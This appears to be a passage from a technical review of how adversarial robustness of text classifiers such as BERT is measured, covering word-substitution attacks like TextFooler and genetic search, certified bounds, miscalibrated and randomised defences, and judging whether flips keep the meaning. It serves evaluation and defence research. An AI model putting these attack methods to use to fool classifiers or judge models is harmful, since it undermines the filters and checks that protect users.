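| Data set and model | 1 change | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, BiLSTM | 64.0% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.0% |
| Short film reviews, BERT | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 84.4% | 68.0% | 54.5% | too slow |
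| IMDB, BERT | 87.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% | too slow |
| Textual entailment, BiLSTM | 43.1% | 23.1% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| Textual entailment, BERT | 28.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

These figures are exact for the sampled texts, and anyone can check them by running the model on the same list of rewrites. Long texts can take hours to verify. With up to three changes allowed, confirming that BERT was robust on one IMDB review took almost 1.8 hours on average, while finding a harmful rewrite, where one existed, took about eight seconds.

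The limit on changes also makes long texts look safer than they are, because three words are more than a third of an eight-word sentence but only a small part of a 215-word review. BERT withstood every combination of up to three changes on 61.5% of the IMDB reviews. When Yang and colleagues' search could change up to a quarter of the words, it fooled BERT on 89.9% of the reviews attacked, with 4.5 changes on average.

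### Certified accuracy as a lower bound

A proof can show that no permitted rewrite changes a text's label without testing the rewrites one by one. The share of texts with such a proof is the certified accuracy. Because a proof can fail even when the model is robust, this share is a lower bound:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ post-attack accuracy

Jia and colleagues use interval bound propagation. A classifier represents each word as a list of numbers. For each position in the text, the method records the smallest and largest value of each number across the original word and its permitted substitutes. From these ranges, it calculates the smallest and largest values the next layer could produce, and repeats this for each layer up to the final score. If even the worst possible score gives the correct label, no combination of substitutions can change the label.

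A spam filter might represent each word by one number and label a two-word message as spam if 2a − 3b is above zero, where a and b are the numbers for the two words. Suppose the first word and its substitutes have the values 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the second word and its substitute have 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest possible score combines the smallest a with the largest b, which gives 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.3. Because that is above zero, this one calculation proves that the filter labels all six versions of the message as spam. For a long text, the work grows with the number of words and substitutes, not the number of combinations.

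The ranges can also be too wide. Suppose a word is represented by the pair (1, 0), its only substitute by (0, 1), and the score is the sum of the two numbers minus 0.5. Both words score 0.5. But the method uses only the range of each number, 0 to 1, so it must allow for (0, 0), which would score −0.5, even though no word has those values. The proof fails although the model is robust. Such errors build up in a network with many layers.

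Jia and colleagues therefore train the model so that the proof works. They minimise a weighted mix of the ordinary error and the upper limit on the error that any substitution could cause. They also adjust the word representations so that a word and its substitutes fit into a smaller range. With fixed representations, they could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy on their development data.

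The table compares certified accuracy with accuracy under a genetic attack for convolutional networks on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The attack used a population of 60 and 40 rounds.

| Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under the genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With random rewrites added to the training data | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| With interval bounds | 74.2% | 75.0% |

For the third model, the true robust accuracy on these reviews lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. Even with unlimited queries, an attack within this search space could flip at most eight more of the 1,000 reviews. The choice of reviews is a larger source of error than the search, since the 95% interval for a sample of this size is about ±2.7 points. Computing the proofs for the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

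The second model's true post-attack accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. Jia and colleagues say that a stronger attack might lower its accuracy further, or that the bounds might be loose. The proof is informative mainly for models trained to be provably robust, and that training reduced the convolutional network's pre-attack accuracy from 89% to 81%.

Evaluators most often test transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. Ivgi and Berant note that the ranges pass through so many layers in these models that they become too loose to be practical. Yang and colleagues mention an alternative by Ye and colleagues, randomised smoothing, which certifies a "smoothed" classifier. This classifier bases its answer on the original model's answers to many random rewrites of the text, so the proof does not apply to the original model.

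The newest method, by Bouri and colleagues, limits how sharply a network's output can change. They prove that if a substitution moves the j-th input number by δ_j, then:

change in output ≤ Σ M_j |δ_j| + ½ Σ T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|

Here M_j is the largest slope of the output with respect to input j anywhere in the permitted range, and T_jk is the largest curvature. An evaluator could use this formula to certify texts, but the first sum is a valid limit by itself because M_j already limits the slope everywhere in that range. Adding the second sum can only weaken the guarantee. Penalising curvature during training may still make a model more robust in practice, but the reported accuracies come from attacks, so they cannot serve as the lower end of the accuracy range as Jia and colleagues' 74.2% does.

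## Defences that mislead the search or answer at random

The way a victim model answers can make post-attack accuracy misleading when the attack has no query cap. If the model's confidence barely changes when words are replaced, a greedy attack such as TextFooler tries its candidates in a poor order and runs out of them, so the measured accuracy is too high. If the model answers partly at random, a long attack will eventually get a wrong label by chance, so the measured accuracy can be too low.

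### How extreme confidence hides the better word

A classifier first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits into confidences that add up to 100%. With two labels, the confidence in the first one is:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap / T))

The gap is the first label's logit minus the second's. T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Lowering it pushes confidences towards 0% or 100%, and raising it pushes them towards 50%. Neither changes the predicted label, which depends only on which logit is larger.

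Suppose an attack on the negative film review from earlier is comparing two replacements for "overlong". An invented model gives these confidences in "negative":

| Text | Gap | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "overlong" | 2.0 | 88.1% | 100% |
| With "endless" | 1.8 | 85.8% | 100% |
| With "lengthy" | 0.8 | 69.0% | 100% |

At a temperature of 1, "lengthy" is clearly the better choice for the attack. At 0.04, the exact confidence with "lengthy" is about 0.999999998. Single-precision numbers, a common format for model outputs, are about 0.00000006 apart just below 1, so the computer stores all three confidences as exactly 1.

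"Endless" and "lengthy" appear tied to the attack, so it may keep "endless" because it comes first alphabetically. If the next replacement lowers the gap by another 1.0, the gap will still be 0.8 and the label will not change, whereas choosing "lengthy" would have brought the gap down to −0.2 and flipped the label. More queries would not help, because the attack never returns to a word it has replaced.

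An evaluator with access to the logits can undo this. Dividing by 0.04 turned the three gaps into 50, 45 and 20. Dividing those by 25 before the conversion restores the gaps to 2.0, 1.8 and 0.8, and so restores the order of the candidates. The evaluator has to do this before rounding, because three scores of exactly 1 don't show the order. The rescaled model and the original always give the same label, so any text that succeeds as an attack on one also succeeds on the other.

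### Robustness that disappears after rescaling

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on DeBERTa, a model similar to BERT, trained to classify short film reviews. They lowered its temperature after training, which raised its average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98%. Its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. Its true robust accuracy cannot have changed, because the model still gave every text the same label.

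A model is miscalibrated when its confidence does not match how often it is right. Raina and colleagues found that training can cause extreme miscalibration by accident. When they tested DDi-AT, an adversarial training method from image recognition, the resulting model was almost 100% confident in nearly every answer. They traced this to gradient normalisation, which rescales each training update to a fixed size. The updates probably keep pushing the logits apart even when the model labels the training texts correctly. When they added gradient normalisation to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, average confidence rose to 99.96%.

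To check whether the robustness was real, they chose the temperature that best fitted the model's confidences to the correct labels of a validation set. They attacked the model rescaled with that temperature, then tested the resulting texts on the original model.

| Training | TextFooler, before rescaling | TextFooler, after | PWWS, before rescaling | PWWS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
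| Ordinary, temperature lowered afterwards | 54.4% | 17.8% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary with gradient normalisation | 47.2% | 18.8% | 53.0% | 21.4% |
| DDi-AT | 56.5% | 18.4% | 61.1% | 23.1% |

Under TextFooler, DDi-AT's apparent gain of 39 points over ordinary training shrinks to about half a point after rescaling. But rescaling does not hurt every defence. A common form of adversarial training without gradient normalisation had 19.9% accuracy both before and after rescaling. Training at a temperature of 200 also kept a gain after rescaling, with 26.8% accuracy under TextFooler against 18.8% for the same training at the normal temperature.

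Raina and colleagues also compared how TextFooler ranked the words for the ordinary model and for the overconfident one. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With only two labels, changing the temperature cannot by itself alter TextFooler's ranking, so rounding is the likely cause. With more labels, the order can change even without rounding. On AG News, which has four labels, lowering the temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%.

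Very low confidence has a similar but weaker effect. Raising the temperature until the film-review model's average confidence was 50.00007% increased accuracy under TextFooler only to 21.0%. In single precision, that average is only about a dozen steps above 50%, but the attack can probably still tell some words apart.

Fitting a temperature to the validation set did not work for this model. Its average confidence stayed at about 50%, and its accuracy under TextFooler was 21.9%. Raina and colleagues then searched directly for the temperature that gave the lowest accuracy under an attack on the validation set, which brought accuracy under TextFooler back down to 17.8%. Evaluators should therefore check that the confidences look reasonable after rescaling.

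They ask researchers to include temperature scaling in every robustness evaluation, and recommend the simple fit as a minimum because the direct search is much slower. A text that succeeds at any temperature also fools the original model, so an evaluator can try several temperatures and combine the results text by text. Other ways of recalibrating a model are less safe. Platt scaling, which has more parameters to fit, was unstable and raised the underconfident model's accuracy under TextFooler to 70.3%.

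### Defences that take a vote

Some defences return coarse scores by design. *SAFER* (2020), a smoothing method from Ye and colleagues, classifies many copies of a text with randomly replaced words and returns the most common label. RanMASK, introduced in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), blanks out random words instead. Zeng and colleagues reason that few copies will contain every word the attacker changed. If an attacker changes two words of a 44-word news item and each copy keeps four words, both changed words appear in only about 0.6% of the copies.

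Researchers are still extending this approach. *CluCERT* (2025) applies it to large language models, and *RobustMask* (2025) applies it to models that rank texts.

If the defence reports the share of votes as its confidence, a vote of 100 copies can only move in steps of one percentage point. When the copies differ little from the original, nearly all of them get the same label and the score stays near 100%. Li, Xu and colleagues compared voting with averaging the copies' logits, which keeps the small differences. Post-attack accuracy on AG News under TextFooler was:

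| Defence | Averaged logits | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words masked | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words masked | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Voting and averaging logits gave the same pre-attack accuracy. Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that voting mainly makes the search harder for attacks that need scores, and they recommend averaging logits when testing a defence. The difference in post-attack accuracy is smallest with 90% masking, probably because the masked copies disagree more often, which makes the vote share more informative.

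Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, took the same precaution with their own defence, RSMI, which adds noise inside the network and masks influential words. Under TextFooler, BERT kept 63.2% accuracy on AG News with averaged logits and 85.4% with voting. They reasonably consider voting a practical defence against attackers who need scores, but the higher figure is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who can work from labels alone.

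They also tested a simpler model that masks one random word per copy. The attack success rate was 86.7% when the model used a single copy and 100% when it averaged 50 copies. Averaging reduces noise, so if a defence looks weaker with more copies, its robustness probably came from confusing the search.

In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) deliberately mislead the attack's search. Their defence, AdvFooler, adds random noise to the numbers that pass between a model's layers, so that the attack ranks the wrong words as important. On IMDB, it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 11.9% to 49.1%, and the average number of queries from 439 to 2,759.

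Hoang and colleagues did not test an attacker who sends each text several times and averages the scores. They acknowledge that the averages would be close to the scores without the defence. Averaging k independent answers divides the noise by √k, so 25 repeats would reduce it to a fifth. The 49.1% therefore applies to an attack that relies on single noisy scores, and an attacker with no query limit who averages them might do much better.

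### Flips that happen by chance

A vote over random copies can also go the wrong way by chance. Suppose a classifier with two labels gets 60% of a text's copies right. A vote of 101 copies will then give the wrong label about 2% of the time. If each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong answer in n repeats is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Error rate per query | 10 repeats | 100 repeats | 1,000 repeats |
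|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An attacker can get past a randomised defence by trying the same input repeatedly. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. They measured it for randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each test image. Accuracy fell as they allowed more attempts on the same image, even when each prediction was decided by a vote over 100 copies. Accuracy stayed constant in a version that used the same noise every time.

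A word-substitution attack spreads its queries over many rewrites instead of repeating one text, but the effect is similar. If the model mislabels each rewrite 2% of the time, an attack that makes 590 queries is almost certain to get a wrong label. It then stops and records a success, although the model would label that rewrite correctly 98% of the time. Post-attack accuracy is therefore no longer an upper bound on true robust accuracy, when this is defined as the share of texts whose most likely label is correct for every permitted rewrite.

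Chance errors still matter if one mistake is enough for the attacker. A spammer who needs a single message to get through could send the same message 100 times. To separate chance errors from the effect of the substitutions, an evaluator can submit each original text as many times as the attack queried the model. If this produces about as many wrong labels as the attack did, the substitutions contributed little.

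### Re-testing the final text

An evaluator can filter out chance flips by running the final text through the model many more times and counting the attack as successful only if most answers are wrong. Moon and colleagues took texts that had fooled their model and re-tested them in 1,000 independent runs. In a typical run, the model classified most of them correctly.

Hoang and colleagues used five repeats and took the most common label. Five repeats are enough for a text with a 2% error rate, where the chance that at least three of the five answers are wrong is less than one in 10,000. They are not enough at a 40% error rate, where the chance of a wrong majority is 32% and it takes about 101 repeats to bring it down to 2%. The query that ended the attack should not count as one of the repeats, since the attack stopped there because the answer was wrong.

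If the evaluator re-tests a rewrite 100 times through TextAttack's cache of past answers, a chance error will come back all 100 times. The re-test therefore has to query the model directly, with fresh randomness each time. The cache doesn't prevent chance errors during the search, because each new rewrite still gets its own random answer.

Re-testing only after the attack has ended can make a model look more robust than it is. If the model misclassifies a candidate by chance, the search stops early. When the re-test then gives the correct label, the text is counted as correctly classified under attack, even though many candidates remain untried. The attack should instead continue whenever the re-test doesn't reproduce the misclassification.

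In Hoang and colleagues' test with a label-only attack, BERT's accuracy was 58.3% without AdvFooler and between 78.8% and 85.7% with it, depending on the amount of noise. They explain that random labels can lead the attack to a text that is not truly adversarial. The attack may therefore have stopped before finding harmful rewrites of some texts, which could make the accuracy measured with AdvFooler too high.

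*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends also running the attack with the randomness fixed. If the attack still fails, it may not be working. Lucas and colleagues fixed the randomness in a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a second model. Accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise. They conclude that most of the robustness does not depend on randomness, but the 21-point gap is large enough to matter. A text that succeeds against one fixed choice of noise still needs to be re-tested with others.

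### How an evaluator can spot the problem

A histogram of the model's confidences is the quickest check for extreme scores. A spike at 100%, or at an even split such as 50% for two labels or 25% for four, is a warning sign. The evaluator should plot scores for the attack's rewrites as well as the original texts. Raina and colleagues' ordinary model was already 97% confident on average before the attack, but its confidence fell to 86% on PWWS's rewrites, while the overconfident version stayed at 99.95%. Counting how often all the candidates for a word receive exactly the same score is also useful.

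Query counts can show that an attack is choosing words poorly. In the AG News tests of Li, Xu and colleagues, RanMASK with averaged logits and a model trained on adversarial examples had almost the same accuracy after TextFooler, but the attack used an average of 583 queries against RanMASK and 405 against the other model. The difference is a reason to repeat the attack with less noisy scores, though it doesn't prove that RanMASK misled the search. The evaluator can also try replacing words in random order. If ranking the words first works no better, the scores are probably giving the attack little guidance.

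If labels flip by chance and every rewrite has about the same error rate, the attack succeeds on more inputs as the number of queries grows, and the accuracy curve approaches zero instead of levelling off at a higher value.

Changing the temperature has no effect on a label-only attack. If such an attack flips more labels than a score-based attack with the same candidate words and constraints, the scores probably misled the score-based search.

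Texts from an attack on another model provide a similar check. Raina and colleagues tested the DDi-AT model on the texts that each attack had produced against their ordinary model. Its accuracy on the PWWS texts was 50.0%, compared with 61.1% when PWWS attacked it directly. An attack should normally do better against the model it can query, so this was a clear warning. But rescaling the scores brought accuracy under PWWS down to 23.1%, so the transferred texts showed less than a third of the drop. With BAE, accuracy was 48.9% on the transferred texts and 39.2% under the direct attack, so this check alone would have missed the problem.

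## Whether the successful substitutions keep the meaning

Post-attack accuracy can also be too low, because an attack may alter a text so much that another label now fits. The model's new prediction is then correct, but the evaluation counts it as an error.

Ivgi and Berant found cases like this among the rewrites that TextFooler's word list and filters allow. One SST-2 review called a film "compelling", and the attack changed the word to "unconvincing", giving "it proves quite unconvincing as an intense, brooding character study". The model correctly stopped labelling the review positive. A BoolQ question asks whether the Chevrolet Avalanche, a pickup truck, has a GMC version. The accompanying paragraph said the truck was not "available" as a GMC. The attack changed "available" to "affordable", so the paragraph no longer answers the question.

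### Why attacks find invalid flips

If a model classifies sentiment accurately, a substitute that makes a positive review less positive will often lower the model's confidence more than a true synonym would. A score-based search therefore favours words wrongly listed as synonyms. With no query limit, it also has many chances to find one in a long review.

PivotAttack, the label-only attack of Liang and colleagues, targets the words that determine a text's label. In "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", it picks "hard" and "resist", where they write that a change "destroys the positive sentiment". They present this as a strength, but if the positive sentiment is gone, the model should no longer label the sentence positive. Their ten-participant study tested whether the attack's word choices made sense to people, not whether the labels still applied.

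More queries can make the rewrites better or worse, depending on the attack. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attacked BERT on short film reviews with budgets of 50 and 150 queries. In TextFooler's successful rewrites, the average share of changed words rose from 11.4% to 14.9%, probably because the extra queries let it succeed on texts that need more changes. For HQA-Attack, a label-only method, the share fell from 25.2% to 14.4%. Like the attack of Maheshwary and colleagues, HQA-Attack starts from a text that already fools the model and then brings that text closer to the original.

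### A stricter search space and a test with people

In TextFooler's original search space, with no limit on queries or changed words, TextFooler and best-first search both succeeded on nearly 100% of texts. Ivgi and Berant considered many of those rewrites invalid and wrote stricter rules. Besides the 10% cap on changed words, they require a replacement to be the same part of speech, pass a sentence-similarity check and not make the text much less predictable to GPT-2, a language model. On BoolQ, the attack must also not change any content word that appears in the question.

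Under these rules, the two attacks together flipped only about 12% of the model's correct predictions on SST-2, 56% on IMDB and 41% on BoolQ.

To check that the rules preserve the correct label, Ivgi and Berant recruited 25 graduate students in language processing. They sampled 100 texts each from SST-2 and BoolQ and 50 from IMDB, and made two rewrites of each, one at random and one with best-first search. Two students labelled each version, and no student saw more than one version of the same text. The table shows how often the students gave the correct label.

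| Data set | Original | Random rewrite | Attacked rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.0% | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| IMDB | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| BoolQ | 89.0% | 91.5% | 83.5% |

Ivgi and Berant conclude that the rules mostly preserve the label, which seems fair. Accuracy is lowest on the attacked rewrites in all three data sets, as one would expect if the search tends to select rewrites that change the label. But the study has only about 200 answers per version, so the 5.5-point drop on BoolQ has a 95% interval of roughly ±7 points.

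They also do not say whether the attacked rewrites included failed attacks. If failed attacks were included, the averages could understate the drop among successful ones. Only about one SST-2 text in eight flips, so a drop of 2.6 points across all texts could mean a drop of about 21 points among the flipped ones.

### Keeping the meaning and keeping the label

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as preserving both the meaning of a text and the label people would give it. Later studies support the claim about labels much better than the claim about meaning.

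Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, showed online workers pairs of original and attacked texts with the changes highlighted. The workers rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 and those from Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack averaged 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues propose. In one case, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable".

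The wording of the question affects the ratings. Morris and colleagues warn that when raters are asked how "similar" two texts are, they tend to give high scores to any pair with mostly the same words.

In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed workers one substitution at a time, with a few words of context, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it kept the meaning. TextFooler's substitutions averaged 3.47, PWWS's 2.70, BERT-Attack's 2.55 and BAE's 1.85. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions scored above 5 ("somewhat agree").

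An attack usually changes several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often all the changes in a text are acceptable. If a share s of substitutions is acceptable and an attack makes i substitutions, the chance that all are acceptable is s^i. TextFooler's share is 0.24, so the chance for three substitutions is 0.24³, or 1.4%. Averaging over the number of words each attack changed, they conclude that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and about 1% of BAE's preserve the meaning.

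This calculation treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that the true share is probably lower, because readers are less likely to accept several changes together. But acceptable substitutions may cluster in the same texts, which would raise the share. In the extreme case, 24% of TextFooler's three-word attacks would preserve the meaning, so the 4% is only a rough estimate.

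Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested directly whether people still give attacked texts the correct label. They asked 378 people to label reviews as positive or negative without seeing the other version of the text. The participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the attacked ones. Among the attacked texts, the figure was 85.9% for TextFooler, not significantly below the originals, and 55.4% for BAE, little better than guessing.

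TextFooler thus often damages the meaning without reversing the sentiment. Morris and colleagues give the example of "Great character interaction", which TextFooler changed to "Gargantuan character interaction". The new phrase is odd but not negative. A substitution can also keep the meaning but change the correct label, as when "wherefore" replaces "why" in a task that sorts passages into modern and early modern English.

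Post-attack accuracy depends on the label, not on whether a substitution keeps the meaning. Meaning is still important for judging the threat, since a spammer gains little from a message that gets through the filter but no longer makes sense.

### How tighter constraints change the result

Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search method but tightened its constraints until people agreed, on average, that the substitutions kept the meaning. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and added a grammar checker. The attack success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB, from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp, and from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews.

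The word-similarity threshold made the most difference. Without it, attack success on IMDB rose back to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% without the sentence threshold and 15.0% without the grammar checker.

Hauser and colleagues found that much of TextFooler's success came from how it applies its similarity check. After each substitution, TextFooler compares the new text with the previous version instead of the original, so the text can drift a little further each time. It measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between the vectors representing the two texts, and its threshold of 0.878 allows an angle of about 29 degrees. Two such steps in the same direction would lower the similarity with the original to 0.54, and three would lower it to 0.07.

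The table shows the results of comparing every version with the original and then raising the thresholds. The post-attack accuracies follow from the success rates and the models' pre-attack accuracies of 94.6% on AG News and 97.3% on Yelp.

| TextFooler's constraints | AG News: success | AG News: accuracy | Yelp: success | Yelp: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 85.0% | 14.2% | 90.5% | 9.3% |
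| Same thresholds, compared with the original | 25.0% | 71.0% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Word similarity 0.8, sentence similarity 0.90 | 7.5% | 87.5% | 11.1% | 86.5% |

Changing only the text that the check uses for comparison raises accuracy on AG News by 57 points. An evaluator who reports an unlimited budget but not this setting omits the more important detail.

Under strict constraints, extra queries may raise the success rate only slightly. Under Morris and colleagues' tightened constraints, TextFooler's search succeeded on 10.6% of short film reviews with an average of 27 queries, while the genetic algorithm succeeded on 12.0% with 4,432.

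Constraints can also be too strict. Hauser and colleagues point out that the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 exclude many substitutions that people accepted. A real attacker could use these substitutions, so accuracy measured under very strict constraints may overstate the model's robustness.

### Language models as judges

Many researchers now ask a language model whether a rewrite is still valid, because this is much cheaper than asking people. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label rewrites from LBA, their label-only attack on BERT. They also asked ten volunteers to label 50 rewrites from each of two data sets. The table shows how often GPT-4o and the volunteers gave the original label.

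| Data set | GPT-4o, original texts | GPT-4o, rewrites | Volunteers, rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 91.5% | 66.2% | 70.4% |
| AG News | 89.4% | 87.4% | not tested |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 94.7% | not tested |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

The volunteers' rewrites came from attacks with a larger query budget, so the last two columns are not exactly comparable. Both suggest that many flips are invalid on short film reviews and few are on IMDB. When one word changes in a short review, fewer other words remain to show the sentiment.

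Attacks can also fool GPT-4o, the judge. When Guo and colleagues ran LBA directly against a version of GPT-4o, the attack flipped 71.7% of the labels on short film reviews with only 50 queries per text. If GPT-4o disagrees with the original label of a rewrite, the rewrite may be invalid, or GPT-4o may have made the same mistake as BERT.

Language models also make errors on ordinary texts, and one kind of error can be more common than the other. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model agreed with human labels for hate speech in 86.4% of cases. It labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. If such a model judged the attacked texts, the estimated share of valid flips would depend on whether the attacks changed labels from hateful to harmless or from harmless to hateful.

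A judge given both versions may approve a rewrite just because the two look alike. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for rewriting texts, therefore reports, alongside the judge's verdict, how much each rewrite changed the text. This measure works less well for word substitution, because changing one word can reverse a text's meaning. A better check is to include pairs with a known answer, as Hauser and colleagues did when they gave human raters pairs such as "good" and "bad" or "sofa" and "couch".

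The question put to the judge also has to match the task. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-written text, reports that at least 92% of its rewrites stayed fluent and on topic. That check would not be enough for a sentiment classifier, because replacing "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a film review reverses the sentiment but leaves the review fluent and on topic.

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) replaces similarity scores with a model trained to detect whether one statement follows from another. This is sensible because such a model learns to recognise contradictions. However, the paper supports this choice by citing Morris and colleagues for a finding that 38% of rewrites change the meaning, when 38% is the share that introduce new grammatical errors.

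*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents a statistical test for whether a language model can replace human annotators. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the others about as well as that person did. The test can be small. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a study of the inner workings of language models, three annotators labelled 50 items for each task. An evaluator should run the test on attacked texts, because a judge that does well on ordinary texts may still accept substitutions that change the meaning.

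### Correcting the accuracy

If people have checked a random sample of the flips, the evaluator can correct post-attack accuracy for the invalid ones. Let v be the share of flips that are valid. Then:

adjusted accuracy = post + (1 − v) × (pre − post)

Here, pre and post are the accuracies before and after the attack. Their difference is the share of all texts that the attack flipped, and the formula adds the invalid part of that share back to post. If pre is 94%, post is 4% and v = 0.6, the adjusted accuracy is 4 + 0.4 × 90 = 40%.

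The share of rewrites to which people give the original label, m, is not quite the share that are valid, v, because people also mislabel some original texts. For a task with two labels, let r be the share of original texts that people label correctly. If the invalid rewrites clearly fit the opposite label, v = (m + r − 1) / (2r − 1). If they are so muddled that readers can only guess, v = (m − 0.5) / (r − 0.5). The table gives v under both formulas for the results of Dyrmishi and colleagues.

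| Attack | People give the original label | v if the label is reversed | v if readers guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 96% | 93% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 82% | 64% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 77% | 54% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 67% | 35% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 57% | 14% |

To narrow the range, the evaluator can let raters answer "neither" or "unclear".

In Lv and colleagues' tests on short film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.4% to 9.5%. With the values of v in the table, the adjusted accuracy is between 12.5% and 15.5%, so the model still looks fragile. With Hauser and colleagues' estimate that 4% of attacks preserve the meaning, the adjusted accuracy would be about 87%. These results are only illustrative, because the values of v come from other models and partly from other data sets. They still show how much the adjusted accuracy depends on whether raters judge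 the label or the meaning.

The adjusted accuracy may still be too high because most attacks stop at the first flip. If an attack replaces "compelling" with "unconvincing" at query 40 and stops, the formula counts the text as correctly classified, even though the attack might have found a valid flip at query 60 if it had continued. In the example with 94% and 4%, every text with an invalid flip might also have a valid one, so the accuracy after a search for valid flips could be from 4% to 40%.

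To narrow this range, the evaluator can have the attack keep searching whenever a judge rejects a flip. A language model is fast enough to serve as the judge during the search. But the attack will then tend to find rewrites that fool both the judge and the victim model, so people still need to check a sample of the flips the judge accepted.

Checking a larger sample of flips makes the estimate more precise. If people check 100 flips and find 60 valid, the 95% interval for v is about 50% to 70%, which gives the adjusted accuracy of 40% an interval of roughly 31% to 49%.

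The evaluator also needs a separate v, the share of flips that are valid, for each model. A defence may block most true synonyms, so a larger share of the remaining flips is invalid. Suppose two models start at 94% accuracy. An attack leaves the first at 20% with half of its flips valid, and the second at 30% with 80% valid. If only valid flips count, the first model's accuracy is 57% and the second's is about 43%, so the model that looked weaker has the higher adjusted accuracy.

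## Choosing a query budget and reporting the result

Researchers disagree about how many queries an attack should get. Some cap the number to give defences a fair test, while others set no cap and record how many queries each attack uses. A third group allows only a hundred or a few hundred per text, arguing that real services would block anything more.

### The case for a cap

Li, Xu and colleagues capped the number of queries attacks could make in their comparison of eleven defences. They argue that attacks with huge numbers of queries are "especially unfair to defenders", because almost no model stays accurate against them. They also used the cap to keep the attacks practical and the benchmark feasible to run.

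Fairness is a weak reason to limit queries if the aim is to find out how robust a model is, because true robust accuracy doesn't depend on how many queries anyone sends. The model that Jia and colleagues trained with interval bounds keeps its 74.2% certified accuracy against any number of queries within its search space. Saving computation is a better reason. Li, Xu and colleagues had to attack twelve models with three attacks on two data sets, a total of 72 runs of 1,000 texts each.

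Their cap of 50 queries per word (2,200 for an average AG News item, 10,400 for an average IMDB review) hardly affects greedy attacks. Against undefended BERT on AG News, the three greedy attacks averaged between 317 and 339 queries. The highest average in their main results was 2,372, for TextBugger against SAFER on IMDB, less than a quarter of the cap for an average review. The cap may still have stopped some individual attacks that needed far more queries than average.

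The cap is too low for population-based attacks, which can average more than 3,000 queries on a news item, so Li, Xu and colleagues left them out. They cite earlier evidence that greedy attacks succeed often enough. This holds for undefended models, but Ivgi and Berant found that a defence can resist a greedy attack and still fail against a different search method. The benchmark therefore ranks defences only by how well they resist greedy attacks.

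Population-based attacks take a lot of computation but are feasible. In 2025, Bouri and Saoud ran both kinds of attack on 1,000 texts per data set, but only against small networks. They attacked BERT with TextFooler alone.

### The case for no cap

Przybyła and colleagues set no query limit in BODEGA, their misinformation benchmark, but report the average number of queries per text. They accept that real services usually limit queries, but the limits vary too much for one cap to represent them all. An attacker who knows the victim model's training data can also train a surrogate, a private model that behaves similarly, and query it without limit.

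Defenders can reply that a rewrite may fool a surrogate but not the victim model. An evaluator can test this by running an attack with no query cap on a surrogate and sending only the finished rewrites to the victim model, using one query for each.

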